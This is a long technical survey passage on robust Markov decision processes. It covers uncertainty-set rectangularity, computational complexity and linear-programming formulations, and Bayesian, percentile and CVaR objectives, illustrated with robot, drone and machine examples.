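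The same conflict occurs in robust MDPs. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes, a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms. In room 1 it earns 1 − p on average. In room 2 it can take 0 or accept a gamble worth 2p − 1 on average. Here p is an unknown number between 0 and 1, the same in both rooms. Before the toss, the robot's best plan is to accept the gamble half the time, because the gamble earns most when room 1 earns least. This guarantees an average of 0.25, while always refusing guarantees only 0. But once the robot is in room 2, the gamble's worst case is −1, so refusing is better.

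A designer can instead commit the agent to its original plan. For the urn, this seems better than making the set rectangular, because the rectangular set includes models that contradict the agent's knowledge that red has probability 1/3. But the Bellman equation cannot find such a plan. It works out the best choice at each state as if the agent were starting there, so it produces only plans that the agent will still want to follow later.

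### Which sets fit dynamic programming

Solving a problem through equations of this kind is called dynamic programming. For any policy and any uncertainty set 𝒰, the planner can solve an equation that minimizes separately at each state. The solution is the worst case over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains 𝒰, so it is never higher than the true worst case over 𝒰. In the two-delivery example, the solution is 0.6 and the true worst case is 1.

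Grand-Clément, Si and Wang prove that, among closed convex sets, only s-rectangular sets make the two equal for every policy, reward function, discount factor and starting distribution. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its models.) If the equation also minimizes separately for each action, only sa-rectangular sets work.

The proof for s-rectangular sets goes as follows:

1. Set γ = 0, so that only the next reward counts. The rewards can then give nature any linear objective at each state.
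2. The equation assigns every state its own minimum. For this to be the true worst case, a single model in 𝒰 has to reach all the minima at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this property simultaneous solvability.
3. Pick any corner of each state's set of transition probabilities. Some choice of rewards makes that corner, or one arbitrarily close to it, the only minimizer at its state. By step 2, and by taking limits where necessary, 𝒰 contains a model that combines all the chosen corners.
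4. Since 𝒰 contains every combination of corners and is convex, it also contains every combination of the points between them. It is therefore s-rectangular.

The two deliveries fail at step 2, because one needs p = 0.3 and the other p = 0.7.

There are exceptions when the set is not convex. Suppose an environment has two states with one unknown probability each, and the set contains the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (½, ½). This set is not rectangular, because it lacks (0, ½), but the equation still holds because (½, ½) is never the only worst case. Grand-Clément's notes extend the result from evaluating a policy to finding the best one. If 𝒰 is not convex, the result applies to its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

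The theorem excludes r-rectangular sets in general, but they work if rewards do not depend on the next state. Nature's choice then depends only on the values V(s′) of the next states. These values are the same whichever state the agent comes from, so the version of a factor that is worst at one state is worst at every state that uses that factor.

The two deliveries share a factor, the chance p of drifting left, so their uncertainty set is r-rectangular. It fails because the first delivery rewards landing on the left and the second rewards landing on the right. Treating each landing as a separate state would remove these rewards, but the deliveries would then lead to different states and no longer share a factor.

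Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) showed in *Robust Markov Decision Process* that, for r-rectangular sets that meet the condition, the best robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case model. The agent therefore doesn't need to randomize.

Researchers introduced r-rectangular sets to make plans less cautious. But when the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for such a set, that answer is also the worst case over the larger rectangular set, so the planner gains nothing from the links between states. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that this undermines the case for r-rectangular sets. The same applies to other sets they found that meet the weaker condition, such as those that are s-rectangular at some states and r-rectangular at the rest. To get a better guarantee from the links, a planner needs a different method, which the theorem does not rule out.

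### A fixed model or a changing one

For the two deliveries, 0.6 is the correct worst case if the wind can change between them, because p could then be 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second. A rectangular set therefore suits an environment that can change at every step within known limits. It can be too cautious if the environment is unknown but fixed.

When 𝒰 is convex and the equation works, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the robust value is the same whether nature fixes one model at the start or changes it in response to the whole history. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) gives a similar result for when nature sees the agent's current action before choosing. The agent and nature can each use the whole history, only the current state and time, or only the current state, and all nine combinations give the same value.

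In other cases, the agent can learn about a fixed model. Suppose the drone again chooses between the left and right pads, but the wind blows either always left or always right, so p is 1 or 0. The drone makes one delivery every two steps, the reward of 1 arrives on the second step, and γ = 0.98. Without memory, the best it can do is toss a coin every time, which is worth 12.4. With memory, it can toss a coin once, see which way the wind blows, and aim that way from then on, which is worth 24.3. Grand-Clément uses a problem with this structure to show that the best robust policy may have to depend on the past. If the wind can change before every delivery, the drone can't use one flight to predict the next, and the best guarantee is again 12.4.

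*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, a policy with memory can achieve a higher value than the robust Bellman equation gives. The equation does not include this gain because it assigns each state one value, regardless of what the agent learned before reaching it.

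Memory stops helping if p can take any value between 0 and 1, even if p never changes. Nature can then fix p at 0.5, and every policy succeeds half the time. The set containing only 0 and 1 is s-rectangular, so the benefit of memory in this example comes from the set not being convex.

A policy that uses the whole past is hard to store because the number of possible histories grows with every step. Discounting helps, since rewards far in the future count for little and a nearly optimal policy can ignore its memory after some point. Grand-Clément and colleagues also describe k-rectangular sets, in which fixing the transitions at some states leaves at most k possibilities for the transitions at the other states. For tasks of fixed length, the planner can use dynamic programming again by adding a summary of the transition probabilities observed so far to the state.

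An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward can learn without any long-run loss. Wang and Si study the case where nature picks one model from a set and keeps it fixed, and the set can link states arbitrarily. They prove that a policy is robust-optimal if its average regret per step shrinks to zero under every model in the set. Ordinary learning algorithms can achieve this, and in the worst case the agent's average reward is as high as if it had known the model from the start.

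The long-run average does not reflect what the agent loses while it learns. Under ordinary learning algorithms, the total shortfall typically keeps growing, for example with the square root of time. Wang and Si propose a policy that starts with the best plan for the worst model and tests whether the observed transitions fit that model. If they don't, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. The expected shortfall from the robust average then stays below a constant, however long the agent runs.

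Both results rely on an assumption called weak communication, which in effect means that the agent can recover from any early mistake. Wang and Si give an example where the assumption does not hold and every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. The assumption would also fail for a drone that could crash while learning about the wind.

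## How hard robust plans are to compute

How quickly a computer can solve a robust MDP depends on the shape of the uncertainty set and on the discount factor.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, which includes the digits of every number. It is strongly polynomial if, in addition, the number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many numbers the input contains, not on how many digits they have. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

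Robust value iteration quickly gets within a given distance of the correct values. Finding an exactly optimal policy can take much longer, because the values of two actions may differ only in a distant decimal place.

### Robust policy iteration

Iyengar also described a method that finds the exact answer:

1. Start with any policy that picks one action in each state.
2. Compute its robust value in every state.
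3. For each state and action, compute the worst-case value of taking that action once and then following the current policy.
4. In each state, switch to the action with the highest such value. Stop if no switch improves on the current policy.

The machine with γ = 0.98 can run at full speed or gently. Robust policy iteration starts with always running at full speed, which has a robust value of 25.3. One gentle step followed by full speed is worth 25.4, so the planner switches to always running gently, which is worth 32.1. One step at full speed followed by gentle running is worth only 31.9, so the method stops after a single change. Robust value iteration needs more than 300 rounds to get within 0.01 of the same final value.

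The method is fast because it permanently discards bad actions. Call an action's gap the amount the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, with nature at its worst throughout. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adapt an argument that Ye published for ordinary MDPs in 2011:

1. If g is the largest gap among the actions a policy uses, the policy falls short of the optimum by at least g in some state, and by at most g/(1−γ) in any state.
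2. Each update multiplies the largest shortfall by at most γ.
3. Let T be the first whole number for which γᵀ is below (1−γ)/2. After T updates the shortfall is below g/2, so by step 1 the policy cannot still be using the action with gap g. It never returns to that action.

Every T updates therefore eliminate at least one bad action. If there are S states and A state-action pairs, at most A − S actions are bad, since each state has at least one optimal action. The method therefore needs at most (A − S)T updates, however many digits the rewards and probabilities have. For γ = 0.98, T is 228. The machine has one bad action, so the bound is 228 updates, although the method needed only one.

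### Evaluating a policy against infinitely many models

Most of the difficulty is in step 2 of the method. In an ordinary MDP, the value of a policy is the solution of a system of linear equations. In a robust MDP, the planner also has to find nature's worst-case distribution, usually from infinitely many possibilities.

Nature's choices can be limited to the corners of each uncertainty set, but a set can have too many corners to list. Suppose an action can lead to 20 states, each with nominal probability 0.05, and each probability can change by up to 0.01. At a corner, ten probabilities go up and ten go down, so the set has 184,756 corners. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier claim of a polynomial-time algorithm for such sets did not account for the growth in the number of corners.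 The claim relied on a method for games in which each player has a list of moves, and nature's list would need one move per corner.

They nevertheless prove that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for these sets when the discount factor is fixed. The sets are sa-rectangular L∞ sets, which limit how much each transition probability can change. Zhong and Ye credit the same group with a similar result for L1 sets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes and are therefore total variation balls.

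Zhong and Ye give a shorter argument that covers both kinds. The planner evaluates a fixed policy by running policy iteration for nature. It chooses a distribution at each state, computes the resulting values, finds the distributions that are worst for those values, and repeats. For L1 and interval sets, the worst distribution depends only on how the next states rank by value, because nature moves probability from the highest-ranked states to the lowest. The chosen distributions can therefore fail to be the worst only if they are based on a ranking that puts two states in the wrong order.

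The proof tracks the largest difference in true value between two wrongly ranked states, which falls by more than half every T updates. It is always a difference between two of the S true values. If such differences are grouped by size, with each group covering a factor of two, there are at most 2S − 3 groups, or 197 for 100 states. The largest difference moves to a lower group every T updates, so it must reach zero once no lower groups remain. One more update then gives the exact value.

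Asadi and colleagues rely on a related lemma about the leading binary digits of sums and differences. Shortly after they proved it, Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version, which they include in the paper.

For L1 and interval sets, Zhong and Ye bound the number of arithmetic steps by a constant times (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS). For Wasserstein sets, S⁷ replaces S⁴. With 100 states, S⁴ is 10⁸ and S⁷ is 10¹⁴, so a strongly polynomial bound does not guarantee a fast computation. These are worst-case bounds, however, and the machine example suggests how loose they can be.

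The inner problem takes little computation for these sets. Asadi and colleagues solve it for L∞ sets by sorting the n possible next states by value, which takes about n log n steps. A general linear programming solver would need about n³·⁵ steps, multiplied by the number of digits.

### One linear program for the whole problem

A linear program (LP) is the problem of choosing values for some unknowns to maximize or minimize a weighted sum of them, subject to limits on other weighted sums. A planner can solve an ordinary MDP as an LP by minimizing the sum of the values V(s) while requiring that, for every action in state s, V(s) is at least the action's reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

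The linear program (LP) for an ordinary MDP does not extend directly to a robust MDP, because the transition probabilities are also unknown and the constraints are no longer linear when they multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values. Zhong and Ye avoid this by writing a whole run of robust policy iteration as one LP, with separate unknowns for each round. Its solutions give the exact robust value and every optimal policy that uses no memory. The result holds for sa-rectangular sets that linear constraints can describe, including total variation, interval and Wasserstein sets (with suitable distances), but not for KL or chi-squared balls, whose boundaries are curved.

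Policy iteration is a far simpler way to solve the machine problem, since it needs only one policy change, while the LP would contain 685 copies of the update step. But the construction lets any advance in linear programming carry over to robust MDPs.

Linear programming can also be reduced to solving robust MDPs. Zhong and Ye describe a robust MDP with one state, one action and γ = ½, in which only the reward is uncertain. Nature chooses a point x that satisfies any given set of linear constraints, and the agent earns half of a weighted sum of x's coordinates at every step. The discounted total equals the weighted sum, so finding the robust value means solving nature's linear program. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all robust MDPs in their class would therefore give one for linear programming. When they published this in October 2026, whether linear programming has such an algorithm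 was an open problem, the ninth on a list that the mathematician Stephen Smale drew up in 1998.

OpenAI settled the question on 24 November 2026 by releasing a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the earlier polynomial-time algorithms may need more operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits. Zhong and Ye had already noted that a strongly polynomial method for their LPs would yield one for the corresponding robust MDPs. The inference from these two results is that every robust MDP in their class has a strongly polynomial algorithm at a fixed discount factor. This matters most for uncertainty sets with unusual linear constraints, since robust policy iteration already had strongly polynomial bounds for the common sets.

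For s-rectangular sets, an LP with rational coefficients cannot always give the exact robust value. If such an LP has an optimum, its optimal value is rational, but the robust value can be irrational, as can the action probabilities of the best policy. For the same reason, no method limited to ordinary arithmetic and comparisons can always find the exact value. Value iteration can still approximate it.

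### Long horizons and games

All these bounds assume a fixed discount factor. If the discount factor is part of the input, even one with few digits can require a huge amount of computation. Writing γ = 0.999999 takes seven digits, but T is then about 14.5 million, and each additional 9 multiplies T by more than ten. Ordinary MDPs can still be solved in polynomial time because their LP does not grow with T, but the LP for robust MDPs does.

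Zhong and Ye connect this limit to parity games, which engineers use to verify software and hardware. In these games, two players move a token around a network of numbered positions forever, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that recurs infinitely often is even or odd. If an exact LP for robust MDPs stayed small when γ was part of the input, and a computer could build it and read off the answer in polynomial time, it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. In October 2026, Zhong and Ye called finding such an algorithm a longstanding open problem.

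Researchers have known quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games since 2017. Their running time grows slightly faster than any polynomial, roughly like n to the power log n. By 7 October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also listed quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games, in which some moves are random. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives a different method for these games, which solves equations whose update step shrinks the largest error. The robust Bellman equation has this property, so the method may apply directly to robust MDPs.

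Parity games now appear to have a polynomial-time algorithm. This is an inference from known reductions and a list in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026). The list includes a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, and parity games reduce to these in polynomial time. OpenAI's linear programming algorithm does not obviously give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) notes that a strongly polynomial linear programming algorithm would give one if it were "of a combinatorial nature", as are many methods that move from corner to corner of the feasible region.

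If the result is correct, parity games are no longer a reason to doubt that robust MDPs with γ in the input have a small LP, though no such LP has been found this way. The result would apply directly to robust MDPs in which nature chooses from a short list of distributions at each state-action pair. Such a problem is a stochastic game of about the same size, so a polynomial-time algorithm for these games solves it for any discount factor.

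The link to games has also produced fast software. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes: Generic, Reliable, Efficient* (2025), Meggendorfer and colleagues use the theory of stochastic games without listing each of nature's moves. Their prototype solves robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute, several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools. It also bounds the error throughout the computation, so a user who stops it early knows how far off the answer might be.

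### When uncertainty links states

Without rectangularity, even computing the robust value of a given policy is NP-hard, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013). The logic puzzle 3-SAT shows why. It consists of true-or-false variables and clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to choose values for the variables that satisfy every clause.

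To turn the puzzle into a robust MDP, give each variable an unknown probability of being true, anywhere from 0 to 1. The environment picks one of the m clauses at random and tests its three conditions in turn, drawing each variable with its own probability. The agent earns 1 only if all three conditions fail. If the puzzle has a solution, the worst model sets the probabilities to match it, and the agent earns 0. If the puzzle has no solution, the agent earns at least 1/m on average, ignoring discounting. This is because the expected return is linear in each probability separately, so it is lowest when every probability is 0 or 1, and any such setting fails at least one clause. Computing the robust value therefore reveals whether the puzzle has a solution. The agent never makes a decision, so all the difficulty lies in finding the worst model.

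The problem is hard because each variable must have the same probability everywhere it appears. A rectangular planner would treat x as true in one clause and false in another, so it would quickly find a worst case of 0 for every puzzle, solvable or not.

In static distributionally robust problems, nature chooses once, at the start, from a set of probability distributions over complete models. These problems are NP-hard for an agent without memory even if the set contains only one distribution, which leaves nature no choice. The proof uses the same puzzle with the roles reversed. Each clause becomes a model in which the agent visits the clause's variables and declares each one true or false. The agent earns 1 if any declaration satisfies the clause. Because it cannot tell which clause it is in, it must give a variable the same value in every clause, so it is certain to earn 1 only if the puzzle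 has a solution.

Policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its return fastest, can get stuck on such problems. Suppose a robot turns left or right at each of two junctions, and one of two maps is correct, with equal probability. Under the first map it earns 2 for turning left twice, under the second it earns 1 for turning right twice, and any other route earns nothing. If a and b are its probabilities of turning left at each junction, its expected return is ab + (1−a)(1−b)/2. If a and b both start at 0.2, lowering them raises the expected return, so the robot ends up always turning right. Its expected return is then 0.5, and any small change lowers it, even though always turning left would return 1.

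For rectangular problems, Wang, Ho and Petrik proved in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2023) that a gradient method avoids this trap and finds a globally optimal policy if it solves nature's problem accurately enough at each step. When states are linked, a gradient search for the worst model can also get stuck, with more serious consequences. Any model that is not the worst overstates the robust value, so the planner would report a guarantee that does not hold.

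Some links between states are easier to handle. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) studies uncertainty sets with a single budget for the total change in all the transition probabilities, measured by an Lp norm, such as the sum of the absolute changes or the square root of the sum of their squares. Once the budget is divided among the state-action pairs, the remaining problem is sa-rectangular, so the whole set is a union of infinitely many rectangular ones. This structure is simple enough to avoid the general hardness result, and Kumar and colleagues use it to build algorithms that compute the robust value of a given policy much faster than brute-force search. Such a budget suits an environment where the total error is limited, but it cannot express the puzzle's requirement that two distant states share exactly the same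 unknown probability, as they would if a drone flew through the same wind at both.

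## Bayesian, percentile and soft-robust objectives

A robust planner treats every model in its uncertainty set alike, however likely each one is. Engineers often have some idea which models are more likely. If they can put a probability on each model, the planner can weigh favorable models against unfavorable ones. The objectives in this section differ in how much extra weight they give to the unfavorable ones.

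### Learning while acting

The simplest objective is the expected return, averaged over the models, for an agent that updates its beliefs. Suppose the two-path robot is on a new floor that is either never slippery or always slippery, with equal probability. The short path then has an expected return of 5 and the long path 6, so for a single trip the robot should take the long path.

If the agent has ten trips to make, it should try the short path once. If the floor is safe, it keeps using that path and earns 10 on every trip, or 100 in total. If the floor is slippery, it earns 0 on the first trip, then switches to the long path and earns 6 on each of the other nine, or 54 in total. The average is 77, compared with 60 for always taking the long path. Even with only two trips, trying the short path first has the higher average, 13 compared with 12.

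The robot needs no separate rule for exploring. It only has to count its beliefs as part of the state, which turns the problem into a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In the standard version, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes, the beliefs are a table of counts φ. The entry φ(s, a, s′) is the number of times that action a in state s has led to s′, plus an initial count that expresses the prior belief. The Bellman equation becomes

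V(s, φ) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ (φ(s, a, s′) / φ(s, a)) V(s′, φ′) ]

where φ(s, a) is the total count for that state and action, and φ′ is the table after adding 1 for the new transition. Exploration comes from φ′. An informative action leads to beliefs from which the agent can choose better later, and the equation counts that gain as part of the action's value.

The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. After t steps there can be |S|ᵗ combinations of state and counts, where |S| is the number of ordinary states, so ten states and ten steps already give about ten billion. A Bayes-adaptive MDP is also a special case of a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part is the true model. For POMDPs in general, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) describes deciding whether any policy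 with memory reaches a given value as PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. Planning is still hard for an agent without memory. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that finding the best policy based only on the current observation and the time is NP-complete for every subclass of POMDPs it studies, except ordinary MDPs.

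Practical methods therefore use approximations. One samples a single model from the current beliefs, acts optimally for that model for a while, and then samples again. Another searches a tree of possible futures, drawing a new model for each simulated run, and converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of runs grows. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) considers only policies without memory and maximizes their weighted average return over a finite list of models. Policies with memory can do better in principle, but those found by existing algorithms did worse in the paper's experiments.

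A Bayes-optimal agent may never discover the best policy, because it stops exploring once the expected gain is less than the reward it would give up. Kolter and Ng proved a related limit in 2009 for methods that add a bonus to rarely tried actions. If the bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action has been tried, then in some environment the method has more than a 15% chance of falling short of the optimum on an unlimited number of steps. Their own method, which is close to Bayes-optimal, uses a bonus that shrinks like 1/n.

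### Guarantees, tails and blends

An average can look good even when one unlikely model would be disastrous. The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor proposed for MDPs in 2010, looks instead for the highest return y that a policy reaches with probability at least 1 − δ:

max over π and y of y, subject to Pr[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under model P, and the probability is taken over the engineers' beliefs about P. Setting δ = 0 gives the worst case, and δ = 0.5 gives the median (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*). In finance, the same measure is called value at risk.

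In the original two-path example, the short path is worth 9.5 with probability 30%, 8 with probability 60% and 5 with probability 10%, so it is worth at least 8 with probability 90%. A planner who wants an 85% guarantee can count on 8 from the short path and takes it. One who wants a 95% guarantee can count on only 5 from it, so the long path, which is worth 6, is better.

In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) object that the percentile criterion doesn't account for how bad the remaining cases are. If the worst floor were certain to make the robot slip, the short path's value there would fall from 5 to 0, but the 85% guarantee would still be 8.

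Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging over the worst fraction α of the engineers' beliefs. For α between 10% and 70%, that fraction contains the whole p = 0.5 case and part of the p = 0.2 case, so the short path scores 8 − 0.3/α. This is above the long path's score of 6 when α is more than 15%. For smaller α, the planner takes the long path.

The term "soft-robust" has two meanings. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, use it for a plain average over the models in the uncertainty set. Their motivating example is a worker choosing between founding a start-up and teaching in a school. A worst-case planner always chooses teaching, however promising the start-up. Lobo and colleagues use the term for a blend of the average and CVaR. In the two-path example, CVaR equals the worst case when α is 10% or less, and the blend then favours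 the short path if the average has a weight above about 0.32.

The long path is worth 6 under every criterion, so the choice depends on the short path's score:

| Criterion | Short path | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over models | 8.15 | Short |
| 85% guarantee | 8 | Short |
| 95% guarantee | 5 | Long |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 6.5 | Short |
| CVaR, worst 12% | 5.5 | Long |
| Half average, half worst case | 6.575 | Short |
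| Worst case | 5 | Long |

The rows for an 85% guarantee and for the worst 12% show how much the tail matters. A planner who asked for an 88% guarantee would still get 8, but the average over the worst 12% is only 5.5.

Derman and her co-authors treat averaging over models as equivalent to planning in one average model. That holds if a new model is drawn at every step, but not if the model is unknown and fixed. Suppose the machine, run at full speed with γ = 0.98, is equally likely to have a 1% or a 2% chance of breaking down at each step. The average of the two values is 29.4, while a machine with a 1.5% chance is worth 28.8. The gap is small here, but planning in the average model also leaves the agent with nothing to learn. In Lobo and colleagues' example of chemotherapy, a patient's condition partway through treatment reveals how they respond to the drug, and a doctor can use that information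 only if the response stays the same.

### Risk aversion as robustness

CVaR can be read as caution under probabilities the planner accepts, or as a worst case over probabilities the planner doubts. Suppose an adversary can change the engineers' beliefs, but can multiply each model's probability by at most 1/α. To lower the plan's expected value as far as possible, the adversary puts as much probability as it can on the worst model, then on the next worst, until the total reaches 1. With α = 20%, the belief in p = 0.5 can rise fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, and the rest goes to p = 0.2. The short path is then worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5, the same as its CVaR.

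The blend has the same form with tighter limits. If the average has weight w, nature must keep each model's probability between w and w + (1 − w)/α times its original value. With w = 0.5 and α = 20%, no probability can fall by more than half or more than triple. The worst beliefs within those limits are 0.15, 0.55 and 0.3. Under them the value is 7.325, halfway between 8.15 and 6.5.

Grand-Clément states the general result. A risk measure turns an uncertain return into a single score, and it is called coherent if it meets four conditions:

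- a return that is never lower never scores lower;
- adding a sure amount to the return adds that amount to the score;
- multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the score by it;
- a mixture of two returns scores at least as well as the same mixture of their scores.

With finitely many cases, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of probability distributions. The KL ball from robust planning corresponds to entropic value at risk. The KL penalty corresponds to the entropic risk measure, which meets every condition for coherence except the one about multiplication. The percentile criterion fails the condition on mixtures, so no set of distributions reproduces it.

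As with a KL ball, nature cannot raise a probability of zero, so maximizing CVaR does not protect an agent against a model that the engineers believe has zero probability.

### Bad luck and bad models

CVaR can apply to the randomness of outcomes as well as to uncertainty about p. Suppose p is known to be exactly 0.2. The short path then yields 0 a fifth of the time, so its average over the worst 20% of outcomes is 0, and a robot that maximizes this average goes the long way. Better data would not change this choice, because p is already known. For the company with a million robots, this caution would be a mistake, because slips average out across the fleet.

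The two kinds of caution are harder to separate in planning over many steps. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that the CVaR of the total return in a known MDP equals the worst-case expected return when an adversary may alter the transition probabilities within a limit. The product of the factors by which the adversary multiplies the probabilities along any path can be at most 1/α. With α = 1/8, it could double the probability of each of three bad transitions in a row, or make a single one eight times as likely. A rectangular uncertainty set has no such limit across steps, so the adversary can choose the worst allowed probabilities at every step.

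*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) extended the result to agents that are also unsure of the model. Nature then divides one budget between making bad models more likely and making bad transitions more likely within each model. The paper's example is an automated taxi whose passenger minds being late, whatever the cause. The route through the city centre is fastest on average, but it is occasionally very slow when heavy traffic combines with a run of red lights. The taxi can learn about the traffic during the day, but not about the lights.

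*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. If the policymaker merged the variation in incomes with the uncertainty about their distribution, the objective would be the average income of the poorest 5% in a population that mixes all the possible distributions. Han and his co-authors instead compute the average income of the poorest 5% under each distribution, then average over the worst half of the distributions. The policymaker can therefore adjust the 5% to reflect concern for the poor and, separately, the half to reflect doubt about the data.

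### Whether the plan survives new information

An agent that maximizes expected return and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is time-consistent, but one that maximizes CVaR is not. Suppose the building is locked all day with probability 0.5, in which case both paths are worth 0. If it is open, there is a 0.2 probability that the floor is always slippery, and otherwise it never is. The robot maximizes CVaR over the worst 60% of its beliefs.

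| CVaR, worst 60% | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| Before trying the door | 0 | 1 |
| After finding it open | 6.7 | 6 |

The robot plans to take the long path but abandons that plan when it finds the door open. The preference also reverses under a 45% guarantee, because the alternative's value rises from 0 to 10 while the long path's stays at 6.

The robot could keep to its plan by becoming more cautious when the door opens. The locked building accounts for 50 of the worst 60 percentage points. The other 10 come from the 50 points in which the building is open, so they are the worst 20% of those cases. If the robot judges the paths by that 20%, the short path scores 0 and it takes the long one. Chow and his co-authors built an algorithm on this idea, with the current risk level as part of the state, and proved that it finds the best policy.

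That proof was wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an MDP in which the algorithm computes a CVaR of 100 but picks an action whose true CVaR is 0. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to how the algorithm evaluates a policy. In the calculation, the agent's later action depends on the risk level, so it changes whenever nature divides its budget differently. A real agent cannot respond to changes that exist only in the calculation, so the computed value can be too high. Godbout and Durand also found an MDP in which no single policy that depends on the risk level is best for every starting level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. An older method avoids the error by tracking the reward earned so far instead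 of the risk level, but it has to compute values over an unbounded range of totals.

The criteria over models are also hard to optimize. Finding the best memoryless policy for a plain average over models is NP-hard, and Lobo and colleagues show that the same is true of their blend. The best policy may also have to randomize. The percentile criterion is NP-hard too, and planners usually approximate it with a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ. The resulting guarantee is valid but can be much too low. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a one-step problem whose three outcomes pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1, with beliefs equivalent to counts of 10, 10 and 1. At 80% confidence, the guarantee from such a set is 0.025. Because the first two outcomes pay the same, only the probability of the third matters, and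 computing the percentile directly gives about 0.15.

Planners can recover both speed and consistency by applying the risk measure at every step. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, solve

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Q_α[ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] }

where Q_α is the α-quantile over the current beliefs about P. A low α makes the agent pessimistic and a high one makes it optimistic. The effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the pessimism. Their algorithm starts with a low α and raises it over time, most of all for actions the agent has rarely tried, so it is careful while it knows little and explores later. Its total regret over T steps, averaged over the prior, grows roughly like √T, so the average loss per step goes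 to zero. The price is familiar from rectangular sets. The equation treats each step as a fresh draw of the model, so the plan ignores what the agent will learn on the way, and the agent learns only because the algorithm solves the equation again as data arrive.

### The argument over priors

Bayesians object that the maxmin rule ignores evidence. Suppose new tests cut the engineers' belief in p = 0.5 from 10% to 0.1%, and the other two possibilities keep their proportions. As long as p = 0.5 stays in the uncertainty set, a maxmin robot still takes the long path. It gives up 2.5 on average to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing 1.

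Maxmin can also prevent the agent from learning. On the floor that is either always or never slippery, trying the short path guarantees only 54 over ten trips, so a maxmin robot never tries it. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, ran a similar test on a machine with two arms. The training data covered only the first arm, which paid out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty pulled that arm on all 100 turns, whatever the other one paid. A Bayesian agent tried the unseen arm before settling on one. It did slightly worse than the penalized agent when the unseen arm was bad and much better when that arm was good.

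Bayesian agents can also be cautious. If a slip destroyed the robot, trying the short path would be worth 50 over the ten trips and the long path 60, so the Bayes-optimal robot would also stay on the long path, but only because its prior includes the danger.

Bayesian planning also addresses the overestimation that comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate. Lobo and colleagues prove that a planner who maximizes the average return over its updated beliefs does no worse on average than it predicted. The proof assumes that the true model was drawn from the planner's prior, which defenders of worst-case rules doubt.

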